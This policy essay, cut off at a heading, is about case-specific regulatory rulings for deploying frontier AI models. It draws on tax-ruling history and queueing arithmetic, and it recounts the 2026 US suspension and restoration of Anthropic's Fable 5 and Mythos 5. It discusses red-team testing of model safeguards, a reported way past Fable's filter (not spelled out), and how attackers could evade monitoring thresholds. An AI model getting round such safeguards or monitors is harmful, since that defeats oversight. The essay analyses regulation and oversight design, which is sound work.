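Cobham, in *Advance tax rulings*, asks whether publishing tax rulings would be enough to control their risks or whether governments should abolish the rulings. Abolition wouldn't stop firms from talking to officials. In 2021 a group of European newspapers reported that Luxembourg advisers had found a substitute for the old rulings. An adviser would allegedly write to the tax office describing a client's plan, and both sides would treat silence as consent. The government denied that this practice existed. If the reports are right, the practice was harder to trace than the old rulings because the tax office never wrote an answer.

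A published ruling at least leaves a record. In the years before Congress required publication in 1976, the IRS released fewer than three percent of its rulings. Large law firms built private collections of rulings and traded copies. Secret precedents also made officials valuable to private employers. In the 1920s, a Senate committee complained of tax practitioners "whose sole stock in trade" was knowledge of the tax office's secret methods.

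The IRS now removes trade secrets as well as names from the rulings it publishes. Publication evidently didn't deter many taxpayers from asking for rulings, though some officials and lawyers had feared it would. The IRS closed about 26,100 requests from taxpayers in 1976, 24,700 in 1978 and 34,400 in 1983. Many of these were routine requests to change an accounting method or period, but letter rulings alone also rose from 4,457 in 1978 to 5,782 in 1981.

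In 1999 the IRS decided to publish its pricing agreements, but companies complained to Congress, which made an exception for the agreements and kept them confidential. A few years later, Senate investigators reportedly found that pushier taxpayers had obtained better deals. The Senate never released the investigators' report and the agreements are still secret, so outsiders can't test the claim.

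### What to publish about a frontier model

Removing the requester's name does a poor job of hiding its identity in a small industry. When Kentucky had to start publishing its tax rulings, anyone reading about a carmaker would know that it was Ford, Toyota or General Motors, because the state has only three car manufacturers. Kentucky reviews such rulings one by one, and Lederman suggests that it could also remove any mention of the industry.

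An AI regulator would do better to name the developer in a published ruling, and delete only the details that could cause harm, than to try to keep the developer anonymous. It couldn't hide the industry, since all its rulings would concern AI, and it couldn't disguise a ruling about an unusual model if only two companies had announced anything like it. Once a developer has announced its service, it also needs anonymity less than a taxpayer does. Before the launch, the regulator could delay publication to protect the developer's plans.

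For the service to 200 security firms, the regulator might divide the material as follows.

| Subject | Publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and digital fingerprint | Weights and training methods |
| Tests | Who ran them, the number of attempts and every success rate | The instructions that got past a block |
| Software flaws | How many the model found and how serious they were | Any flaw that the software's maker hasn't repaired |
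| Users | The number and type of firms, and how the developer vets them | The firms' names and account details |
| Monitoring | The most damage a thief could do before detection | The exact signs that alert staff |
| Decision | The risk accepted, the reasons and the conditions | Only the parts that reveal something listed above |

The fingerprint is safe to publish because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, and readers can use it to see whether two rulings cover the same version. Monitoring details need more care, because if the public version said that staff investigate any account that scans more than 40 programs an hour, a thief would scan 39 to avoid investigation. The regulator could instead publish the total it had accepted, 200 hostile scans per theft, and keep the alarm settings confidential.

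Developers will want to delete more than this. The regulator could require a written reason for each deletion and let someone outside the agency review it. It should also give each deletion an end date where possible, since details of a software flaw usually become less dangerous once customers have installed the maker's fix. Readers would also need to know the criteria the regulator applied. The US government has not published the criteria for its own reviews of frontier models.

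A former IRS lawyer predicted that a pricing agreement would look like Swiss cheese after redaction, and some AI rulings would too. But even if a redacted ruling showed only that the regulator had accepted 1,000 hostile scans a year from one developer, a reader could still ask why it had refused 900 from another.

### Who else should take part

Published reasons are the best protection against favouritism between developers, because a competitor can ask for the same terms or challenge the difference in treatment. They protect much less against capture by the industry as a whole. If the regulator accepts weak safeguards from everyone, every developer benefits, so none has a reason to complain.

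Someone outside the industry therefore needs a chance to object. The regulator could publish a short description of each request and give hospitals, software makers and independent researchers 14 days to comment. They might know about dangers the developer had overlooked, as commenters on the IRS's property rule knew about railway tunnels. Competitors could comment too, though some would do so mainly to delay a rival. More seriously, commenters would see only the redacted request, so they couldn't judge a safeguard whose details were secret. If a launch was confidential, it might not be possible to take comments beforehand.

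A public advocate, a lawyer or engineer with access to the full file, could fill this gap by arguing against the request. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance hears only from the government in most cases, but since 2015 it has been able to appoint an outside expert from a panel with security clearances to argue when a case raises a new or significant question of law. An AI regulator could likewise call on an advocate when a request raises a new question, such as the first request to let a model work unattended, and leave routine renewals to its staff.

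The advocate would need an employer other than the regulator. Lederman argues that any body overseeing tax rulings needs the same independence, because the tax agency could otherwise capture it. Lederman also warns that an overseer needs enough expertise to understand what it reads. People with that expertise in frontier AI often work for the developers, so the advocate might have to recruit from universities and pay well. Even a good advocate could only present arguments to the regulator, which wouldn't help much if the regulator's leaders had already decided to approve everything.

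Rotating staff is cheaper and would prevent anyone from holding one post for 22 years, as Kohl did. But companies valued Kohl partly because he never changed his mind. After he retired, his office began to reverse some of his rulings, a year before the leak. Rotation therefore makes it more important that rulings bind the agency regardless of who signed them.

Having several officials also doesn't help if requesters can choose among them. In the 1970s, Dutch tax advisers submitted the same question to different inspectors and used the most favourable answer. The Netherlands eventually assigned its rulings to a single team in Rotterdam, and some of the advisers moved to Luxembourg. The IRS now assigns letter rulings under a policy meant to stop practitioners from influencing which lawyer gets their case. An AI regulator with six specialists could assign two to each request by lot, excluding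 anyone who had handled that developer's previous request. Each new pair would know less about the developer's systems and need longer to reach a decision.

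## How long rulings take

Rotating officials, inviting comments and hearing a public advocate would all slow rulings down, and many are slow already. Agencies usually announce a target time for answering, but it often leaves out part of the wait. They publish much less about how long they actually take.

### Promised and actual times

| Decision | Promised time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| US private letter ruling | Generally 180 days | Six to nine months, by a law firm's estimate in 2022 |
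| Health inspector general's opinion | 60 days after acceptance, with pauses | Six months or longer, according to one adviser |
| US export advisory opinion | 30 days | Late, according to an industry adviser in 2025 |
| US export licence | 90 days, then referral to the President | 62 days on average in 2025 |
| Australian private ruling | 28 days once the file is complete, in 80 percent of cases | 82 percent met the target from July to October 2026 |
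| Indian advance ruling, until 2021 | Six months | Years, in many cases |

The 180 days for American tax rulings come from the IRS's *32.3.2 Letter Rulings* (2022), part of the manual for the agency's lawyers. Staff who expect to miss the target should warn their superiors by day 165. The Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA (2010), checked 65 rulings that the IRS had completed in fiscal years 2007 to 2009, when its lawyers were supposed to finish within 120 days and had another 60 for missing information and paperwork. Fifty took longer than 120 days, and 15 of those took longer than 180. The fifty averaged 276 days, or about 209 without one that took 3,548 days, almost ten years. The auditors couldn't tell why the slowest 15 were late because the case files didn't record the reasons. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) still put the usual wait at six to nine months.

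The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) has a statutory deadline of 60 days to answer a request, but the count often pauses. According to OIG's *Advisory Opinions FAQs*, the office first takes up to ten days to review a request. The 60 days start when it formally accepts the request. Under the regulation in the eCFR, they pause while the office waits for more information, for payment, for permission to exceed a cost limit the requester has set, or for an outside expert's opinion. If the requester takes 30 days to answer questions and the expert takes another 45, the office can reply 145 days after the request arrived and still meet its deadline. A health care adviser quoted in AAPC's *OIG Advisory Opinion Process Can Be Long, Arduous and Costly* thought the process could easily take six months or more. That is only one person's impression, but it is consistent with the rules. A frontier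 AI request would pause this kind of deadline repeatedly, since it would need both outside experts and several rounds of questions.

American exporters are supposed to get an advisory opinion within 30 calendar days and a product classification within 14, according to CustomsMobile's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025) reported that a member of an industry panel that advises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) complained in June 2025 of delays with the opinions.

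Better figures exist for export licences, which are compulsory approvals but are handled by the same bureau. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications the bureau processed in 2025, up from 60 days in 2024. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and partly blamed the loss of about 20 percent of the Commerce Department's staff. But by the bureau's figures, nearly all of the increase had happened by 2024. The staff losses may better explain why BIS processed a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than its annual average for 2019 to 2023.

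Exporters describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 percent of respondents said their licences took more than 180 days on average. Only 31 people gave substantive answers, most of them from the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences were probably more willing to reply. But the official average covers only the applications that BIS finished. An agency that decides 90 easy cases in 30 days each and leaves ten hard ones undecided can report an average of 30 days. Several firms in the survey had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn where their applications stood, so delay can also create the privileged access that rulings are prone to.

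The Australian Taxation Office's *Current year performance* (2026) shows that the agency finished 82 percent of private rulings within 28 days of having all the information. Its *Service commitments 2025–26* (2026) gives 84 percent for the previous full year. If a request is too complex for 28 days, officials try to contact the taxpayer within 14 days to agree on a later date. A request about a frontier model would almost always need a later date, and the published results don't show how far off those dates are.

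Vacant posts can stop an office from deciding cases, as happened in India. Its Authority for Advance Rulings, set up in 1993 mainly to tell foreign investors how India would tax them, had six months by law to answer. A retired senior judge had to lead it, but the posts of chair and vice-chair stayed empty for long periods and applications piled up for years. In 2021 Parliament replaced the authority with boards of two senior tax officials, who were easier to find. The new boards' rulings don't bind either side, and both the taxpayer and the tax department can appeal to a High Court. India gained speed but lost much of the certainty and independence that had made the old rulings attractive.

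### Compared with writing a rule

A general rule doesn't always take longer than a case-specific ruling. The IRS needed 27 months to turn its proposed definition of real property into a final rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed its rule on disparate impact in November 2025 and finished it the following April. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took a little over nine months from the first drafting meeting to publication. These periods leave out the work done before each proposal, which can take years, but a finished rule settles the question for everyone it covers.

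A firm at the back of a long queue may therefore wait longer for its ruling than it would for a rule. Thomson Reuters' *IRS 2025 Advance Pricing Agreement Report Released* (2026) puts the median time to complete an IRS pricing agreement at 41.6 months, well over a year longer than the property rule took. At the end of 2025, 622 requests were pending. The office completed 156 agreements in 2023, 142 in 2024 and 110 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026). At the 2025 pace, it would need more than five and a half years to clear the backlog even if nobody else applied. Part of the time each agreement takes is spent negotiating with foreign tax authorities, which more IRS staff could only partly speed up.

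### Why queues grow so quickly near capacity

Suppose an office can decide 50 requests a year if it always has one to work on, so that an average request takes 7.3 days of work. If 40 requests arrive each year, the office has a fifth of its time to spare, but some requests still have to wait because they arrive at uneven intervals. The office can't save the idle time from a quiet week for a later week when four requests arrive together.

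A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to the decision as 1/(capacity − arrivals), in years. Over a long period, the office must go from three open files to four about as often as it goes from four back to three. Requests arrive at a rate of 40 a year, and the office can decide 50 a year, so it must spend only 40/50, or 0.8, times as much time with four open files as with three. The same ratio holds at every length of the queue, which gives an average of 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 open files. With 40 requests arriving a year, each therefore stays open for an average of 4/40 of a year, or about 37 days.

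| Requests a year | Spare decisions a year | Average open files | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 15 days |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 37 days |
| 45 | 5 | 9 | 73 days |
| 48 | 2 | 24 | Half a year |
| 49 | 1 | 49 | One year |

Going from 40 requests to 48 adds a fifth to the workload and makes the average wait five times as long, raising it to half a year. The wait would be just as long if staff losses cut capacity from 50 to 42 while 40 requests kept arriving. If the office lost a fifth of its capacity, it would have no slack and the queue would grow without limit.

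The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average and that the office handles them one at a time from a single queue, in order of arrival. It also assumes that most requests take little work and a few take a great deal, and that nobody withdraws a request. The half-year average would fall to about 95 days if every request took the same amount of work, and would rise if rival developers launched in the same weeks.

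The averages also describe the long run. For its first few years, a new office with 48 requests a year would issue rulings faster than the averages suggest, which could mislead its managers into thinking it had enough staff. Once a backlog formed, it would also clear slowly. Clearing ten extra requests would take a year of spare capacity at the office that receives 40 requests a year and five years of it at the office that receives 48.

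### How fast frontier models change

The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.3, 59 days later, on 14 August, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Neither release needed an American ruling, but if Z.ai had asked for one on the day it released GLM-5.2 and waited 180 days, the answer would have come about four months after GLM-5.3. Even the health inspector general's 70 days, with no pauses, would have ended after GLM-5.3 was released. The 30-day access period in the US government's 2026 arrangements for frontier models fits this pace better.

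Developers update running services more often than they release new models. If a dozen developers each had one deployment and asked for a new ruling every month, they would send 144 requests a year to an office that can decide 50. Approving planned changes in advance would make most of these requests unnecessary, and without it the regulator's backlog would keep growing.

### What the testers have to work with

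For AI, the slowest step may be testing. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this work. CAISI has agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and has renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In 2026 it also published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

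CAISI does this on an operating budget of $15 million a year, according to IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to increase that budget. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in statute, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Britain's AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025, more than five times CAISI's.

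If CAISI spent its whole budget on 50 requests, it would have $300,000 for each and nothing left for its other work. Whether that is enough depends on what the testers have to show. In the earlier example, they had to try to get past a block about 3,000 times in a row without success to show that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. If each attempt lasts ten minutes and the testers can run 100 copies of the model at once, they finish in five hours. If the model works unattended for ten hours per attempt, as newer deployments allow, the same test takes 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, for one block on one version of the model. More computing power would shorten the test, but it would do little to speed up the human experts who look for weaknesses that no automated test includes.

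Money and computers also don't help if the testers come in too late. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline in 2026, and that CAISI had little part in the decision.

### Paying for speed

Fees can pay for more reviewers. The IRS now charges $43,700 for an ordinary letter ruling, with reduced fees for some small organisations, according to the accounting firm RSM. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-1* (2026), a new pricing agreement costs $121,600. Fifty requests at that price would bring in about $6.1 million, or two-fifths of CAISI's budget. Each fee would be negligible for a leading AI developer.

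The pricing agreements are the IRS's most expensive rulings and among its slowest, so a high fee does not guarantee a quick ruling. Fees speed up rulings only if the agency may keep the money and can hire specialists, and the best candidates in AI can earn far more from developers. High fees also shorten the queue by driving away the poorest requesters, whose plans may be no less dangerous. An agency that depends on fees has a further reason to please requesters. Charging every developer an annual levy, whether or not it asks for a ruling, would weaken that incentive.

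### Deadlines and approval by default

A deadline needs a consequence for missing it, and the simplest is to treat silence as approval. French tax law does this after three months for some questions, such as whether a company qualifies for the tax breaks for innovative young firms. A mistaken approval there costs the treasury some revenue.

If requests in the queueing model were approved automatically when nobody had started on them after 60 days, about four of every 48 requests a year would go through unread. With 60 requests a year, which is more than the office can handle, between 11 and 12 would go through unread. The developers of the riskiest plans would gain the most, because they could submit a huge file when the office was busiest. Approval by silence also produces no stated reasons that anyone could check, as with the silent approvals alleged in Luxembourg.

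Treating silence as refusal avoids approving plans that nobody has read, but it lets an agency block a plan without explaining why. American merger law takes a middle course. Large merging companies must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the companies may close the deal, but the government can still sue them later. For AI, this approach would suit only changes that are easy to reverse.

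A missed deadline can also send the case to someone more senior. Under BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, the bureau must resolve an export licence application within 90 days or refer it to the President. If the exporters in the CSIS survey are right, many applications have stayed in the bureau for twice that long. A President is also unlikely to have time for thousands of overdue licences. Referring overdue requests to a named official with a small caseload, and publishing a list of them, would probably work better. A bill before the U.S. Congress would at least expose stalled applications by requiring reports on the average and median processing time for export licences and on how many are on hold.

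### Doing less work on each request

When an office is near capacity, a small reduction in the work per request greatly shortens the wait. If the office with 48 requests a year cut the work on each by a tenth, its capacity would rise to about 56 requests a year and the average wait would fall from half a year to 48 days.

A regulator can save work by having the requester do more of it. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2023-26* (2023), a company can get a ruling on a corporate transaction in about 12 weeks if it supplies a draft of the ruling and answers questions within seven business days. The IRS can end the fast track if it runs short of staff. It also doesn't accept a planned closing date as a sufficient reason to go faster than 12 weeks, and an AI regulator should treat launch dates the same way, since the developer chooses them. The danger is that the regulator will simply sign the requester's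 draft. Marius Kohl's office in Luxembourg was quick partly because it signed what advisers had written. A regulator could let the developer draft the description of the facts but write the reasons and conditions itself.

Short forms can work for familiar questions. CPA Practice Advisor reports that the American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, has asked for a cheaper category of ruling for small companies that made routine mistakes in their tax elections. TIGTA went further. After finding that the IRS had issued more than 150 letters on each of four issues in three years, it recommended an annual review of whether general guidance could replace them. For AI, a developer might use a short form to confirm that a new service matches an approved one in every listed respect. This would save time, but precedent drift begins with such comparisons, because a reviewer who checks only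 the listed similarities won't notice other differences.

The regulator can also answer a narrower question. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Cautions on Scope of ‘Significant-Issue’ Ruling Program* (2026) quotes an IRS official who said the agency doesn't want "to go super-deep" on every issue in a transaction but wants to be free to raise an obvious concern. A ruling on only one of an AI system's safeguards would be quicker, but it wouldn't protect the developer if the danger came from how that safeguard worked with the others.

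### Sharing tests and using AI reviewers

Several rulings can use the same tests. If one model runs in five services, the regulator can measure how well it finds software flaws once, then examine each service's users and safeguards separately. Governments can also share tests, and CAISI and the British institute have already carried out a joint exercise. But a mistake in a shared test affects every ruling that relies on it, and two teams working separately are more likely to find different weaknesses. Sharing therefore makes most sense for expensive measurements of the model itself, and each regulator should still try to break the safeguards on its own.

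AI systems could take over much of the routine work. They can check a file for gaps, compare a plan with every earlier ruling and run thousands of attacks on a filter overnight. By the arithmetic above, even modest help would greatly shorten the queue. But developers can use the same systems to write more and longer requests, which would offset some of the gain.

The bigger drawback is that the reviewing model may not be independent. The best one may come from the company whose request is under review, or from its main competitor. A model may also share the blind spots of the model it is examining, and a developer could test drafts of its request on a similar model until one passed. The regulator could use models from at least two companies and plant known errors in some files to see how many the models catch. It should also have a person decide any question that no earlier ruling has answered,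 so human judgment would still limit how quickly the hardest requests are resolved.

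## The US government's decisions on single frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted against two new AI services three days after they launched. An IRS ruling, by comparison, typically takes six months or more. The government used a tool from export law that it had never applied to an AI model, and it published neither the order nor its reasons. Outsiders know about these events from an executive order, letters that journalists obtained, the companies' statements and one official's testimony to Congress.

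### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model".

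The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users whom the developer and the government can choose together. News reports usually describe this period as 30 days before the public release. However, a developer that used all 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks with the model would launch publicly about 44 days after first giving the government access.

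Asking whether a model is covered is similar to requesting a case-specific ruling, but the answer is much less useful to the developer because it classifies the model without settling whether any deployment is lawful. The government also doesn't promise to refrain from further action on a model it has examined, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. But another clause preserves every power that agencies already had, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

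### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letters

On 9 June Anthropic released two services that ran on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it for defensive security work. Anthropic said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards.

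At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. BIS, the export control agency, sends letters of this kind to single companies. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

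The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and announced the shutdown that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later confirmed that several less capable models, including some from its competitors, could produce the same results. No tester had found a general way to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it had some outside support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according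 to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

In theory Anthropic could have applied for licences. It described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a thousand of 100 million users had needed a separate licence, there would have been 100,000 applications, more than three times the number BIS processed in 2025. The bureau could have issued one licence for a whole class of users, but the company and the government negotiated instead. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks.

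On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

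This second letter was the closest thing in the episode to a conditional no-action letter, because it concerned one service with named users and rested on an official's finding about safeguards. It also showed that the government could separate the two deployments, which it had not done on 12 June. The reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards. Mythos users already worked with fewer safeguards, so the weakness gave them little they did not already have and was a poor reason to cut off vetted defenders.

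On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search its models for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government research. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

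Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, officials at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a persistent user will probably get through before long unless the monitoring staff close the account, but this hardly matters if the user gains only what weaker models already offer. The government has never published the success rate it would accept, so the next developer can't tell whether the filter was necessary or merely helped the negotiations.

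### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on the day of the second letter, but only to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and was limiting the first release at the government's request. It had also told officials which partners were taking part. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI didn't want this to become "the long-term default".

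The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the models the next day. No law required the company to wait, but it decided to do so two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to shut down its best models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have taken note of the shutdown.

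Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, later said something similar publicly at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

This is roughly what Givati's account of hold-up predicts. OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales, while Anthropic lost 19 and had to cut off existing customers. In July, Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

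The episode is also a partial exception to the leniency problem, since the government readily disrupted a public service. But Fable 5 was only three days old, so few businesses can have depended on it. Pressure to restore it built quickly, and the government relented in less than three weeks.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The Commerce Department has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly, mostly about semiconductors and chip-making equipment bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such a letter usually concerns particular customers and often comes before a broader public restriction. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

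Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But the regulation applies only to listed countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

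Both grounds also hold only if using a model remotely counts as exporting it. When an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a foreign colleague there, US law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, called a deemed export. The letter applied this idea to anyone who typed a question into Fable 5.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using Fable counts as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Fable's users send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights, design or source code. The case for a deemed export is stronger for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, since anyone who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology.

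The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled people can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is a good reply based on the wording of the regulations, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

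Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that each answer could instead count as controlled technology if somebody needs it to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the difficulty about access, because the model clearly releases its answers to the user. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers would help to develop.

The department had also taken the opposite position for years. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reported in June 2026 that companies across the industry had relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

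The industry had come to treat three BIS opinions, each written for an individual requester, as settled law, and the Anthropic letter shows how risky that was for companies. The department acted as if the opinions didn't exist but left them online, so a cloud company reading them that summer couldn't know whether they still described the law. BIS could have withdrawn them or explained why a frontier model differs from ordinary cloud software. One plausible difference is that a customer could use a frontier model, unlike a rented accounting program, to break into a hospital's computers.

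No court has resolved the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of disruption. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would have decided independently what "export" means, and the department might well have lost. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on it.

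### No review by other departments

The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for ordinary export licences. Kessler told the House committee that the letter to Anthropic hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, because BIS doesn't necessarily use the same process for is-informed letters.

In practice, the government needed less internal agreement to stop a service worldwide than to let one company ship a restricted machine tool. There is some logic to this, since a licence permits something officials might regret and a stop order can be lifted. But a stop order can also do great damage, and officials from another department might have asked why this one covered every foreign national or included Mythos.

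Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI had little part in the decision. Both accounts could be true if officials elsewhere in the government used CAISI's test results without asking for its advice. The department could settle the question by publishing a dated summary of the evaluation without the technical details.

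### The framework the White House kept private

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline, but the White House wouldn't say what it contained. The next day officials presented it to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Industry had already sent back changes to a draft. Attendees couldn't scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

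*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports the framework's main terms, as described by people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, let few employees use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They reportedly asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which is sensible because an early version wouldn't be the one deployed.

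The framework's exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Nobody can recall published weights, so review before release matters most for these models. The framework covers hosted services, which a government can stop overnight, as the US government had just shown. The exclusion may be a compromise with companies that publish their models, or it may reflect the view that closed models were well ahead at the time. Outsiders can only guess at the reason because the framework's text has not been published.

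According to Axios, the framework also doesn't include a way for companies to report serious incidents to the public. It leaves unclear whom a developer should contact and who can see the models. Companies outside the meeting knew even less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that they might not volunteer for review because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to.

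The White House had still not released the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two articles are not independent. However, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* had also reported in September that the framework was unpublished.

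Developers have kept releasing their strongest models in stages. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

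Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, paying customers were due to get it within days, and only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest hacking capabilities. The rollout closely resembled the government's arrangement for GPT-5.6, except that OpenAI presented the extra testing as its own decision. A developer may stage a release out of caution or because an official asked it to, and customers depend on the developer to tell them which as long as the government's decisions stay private.

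### The case for acting quickly

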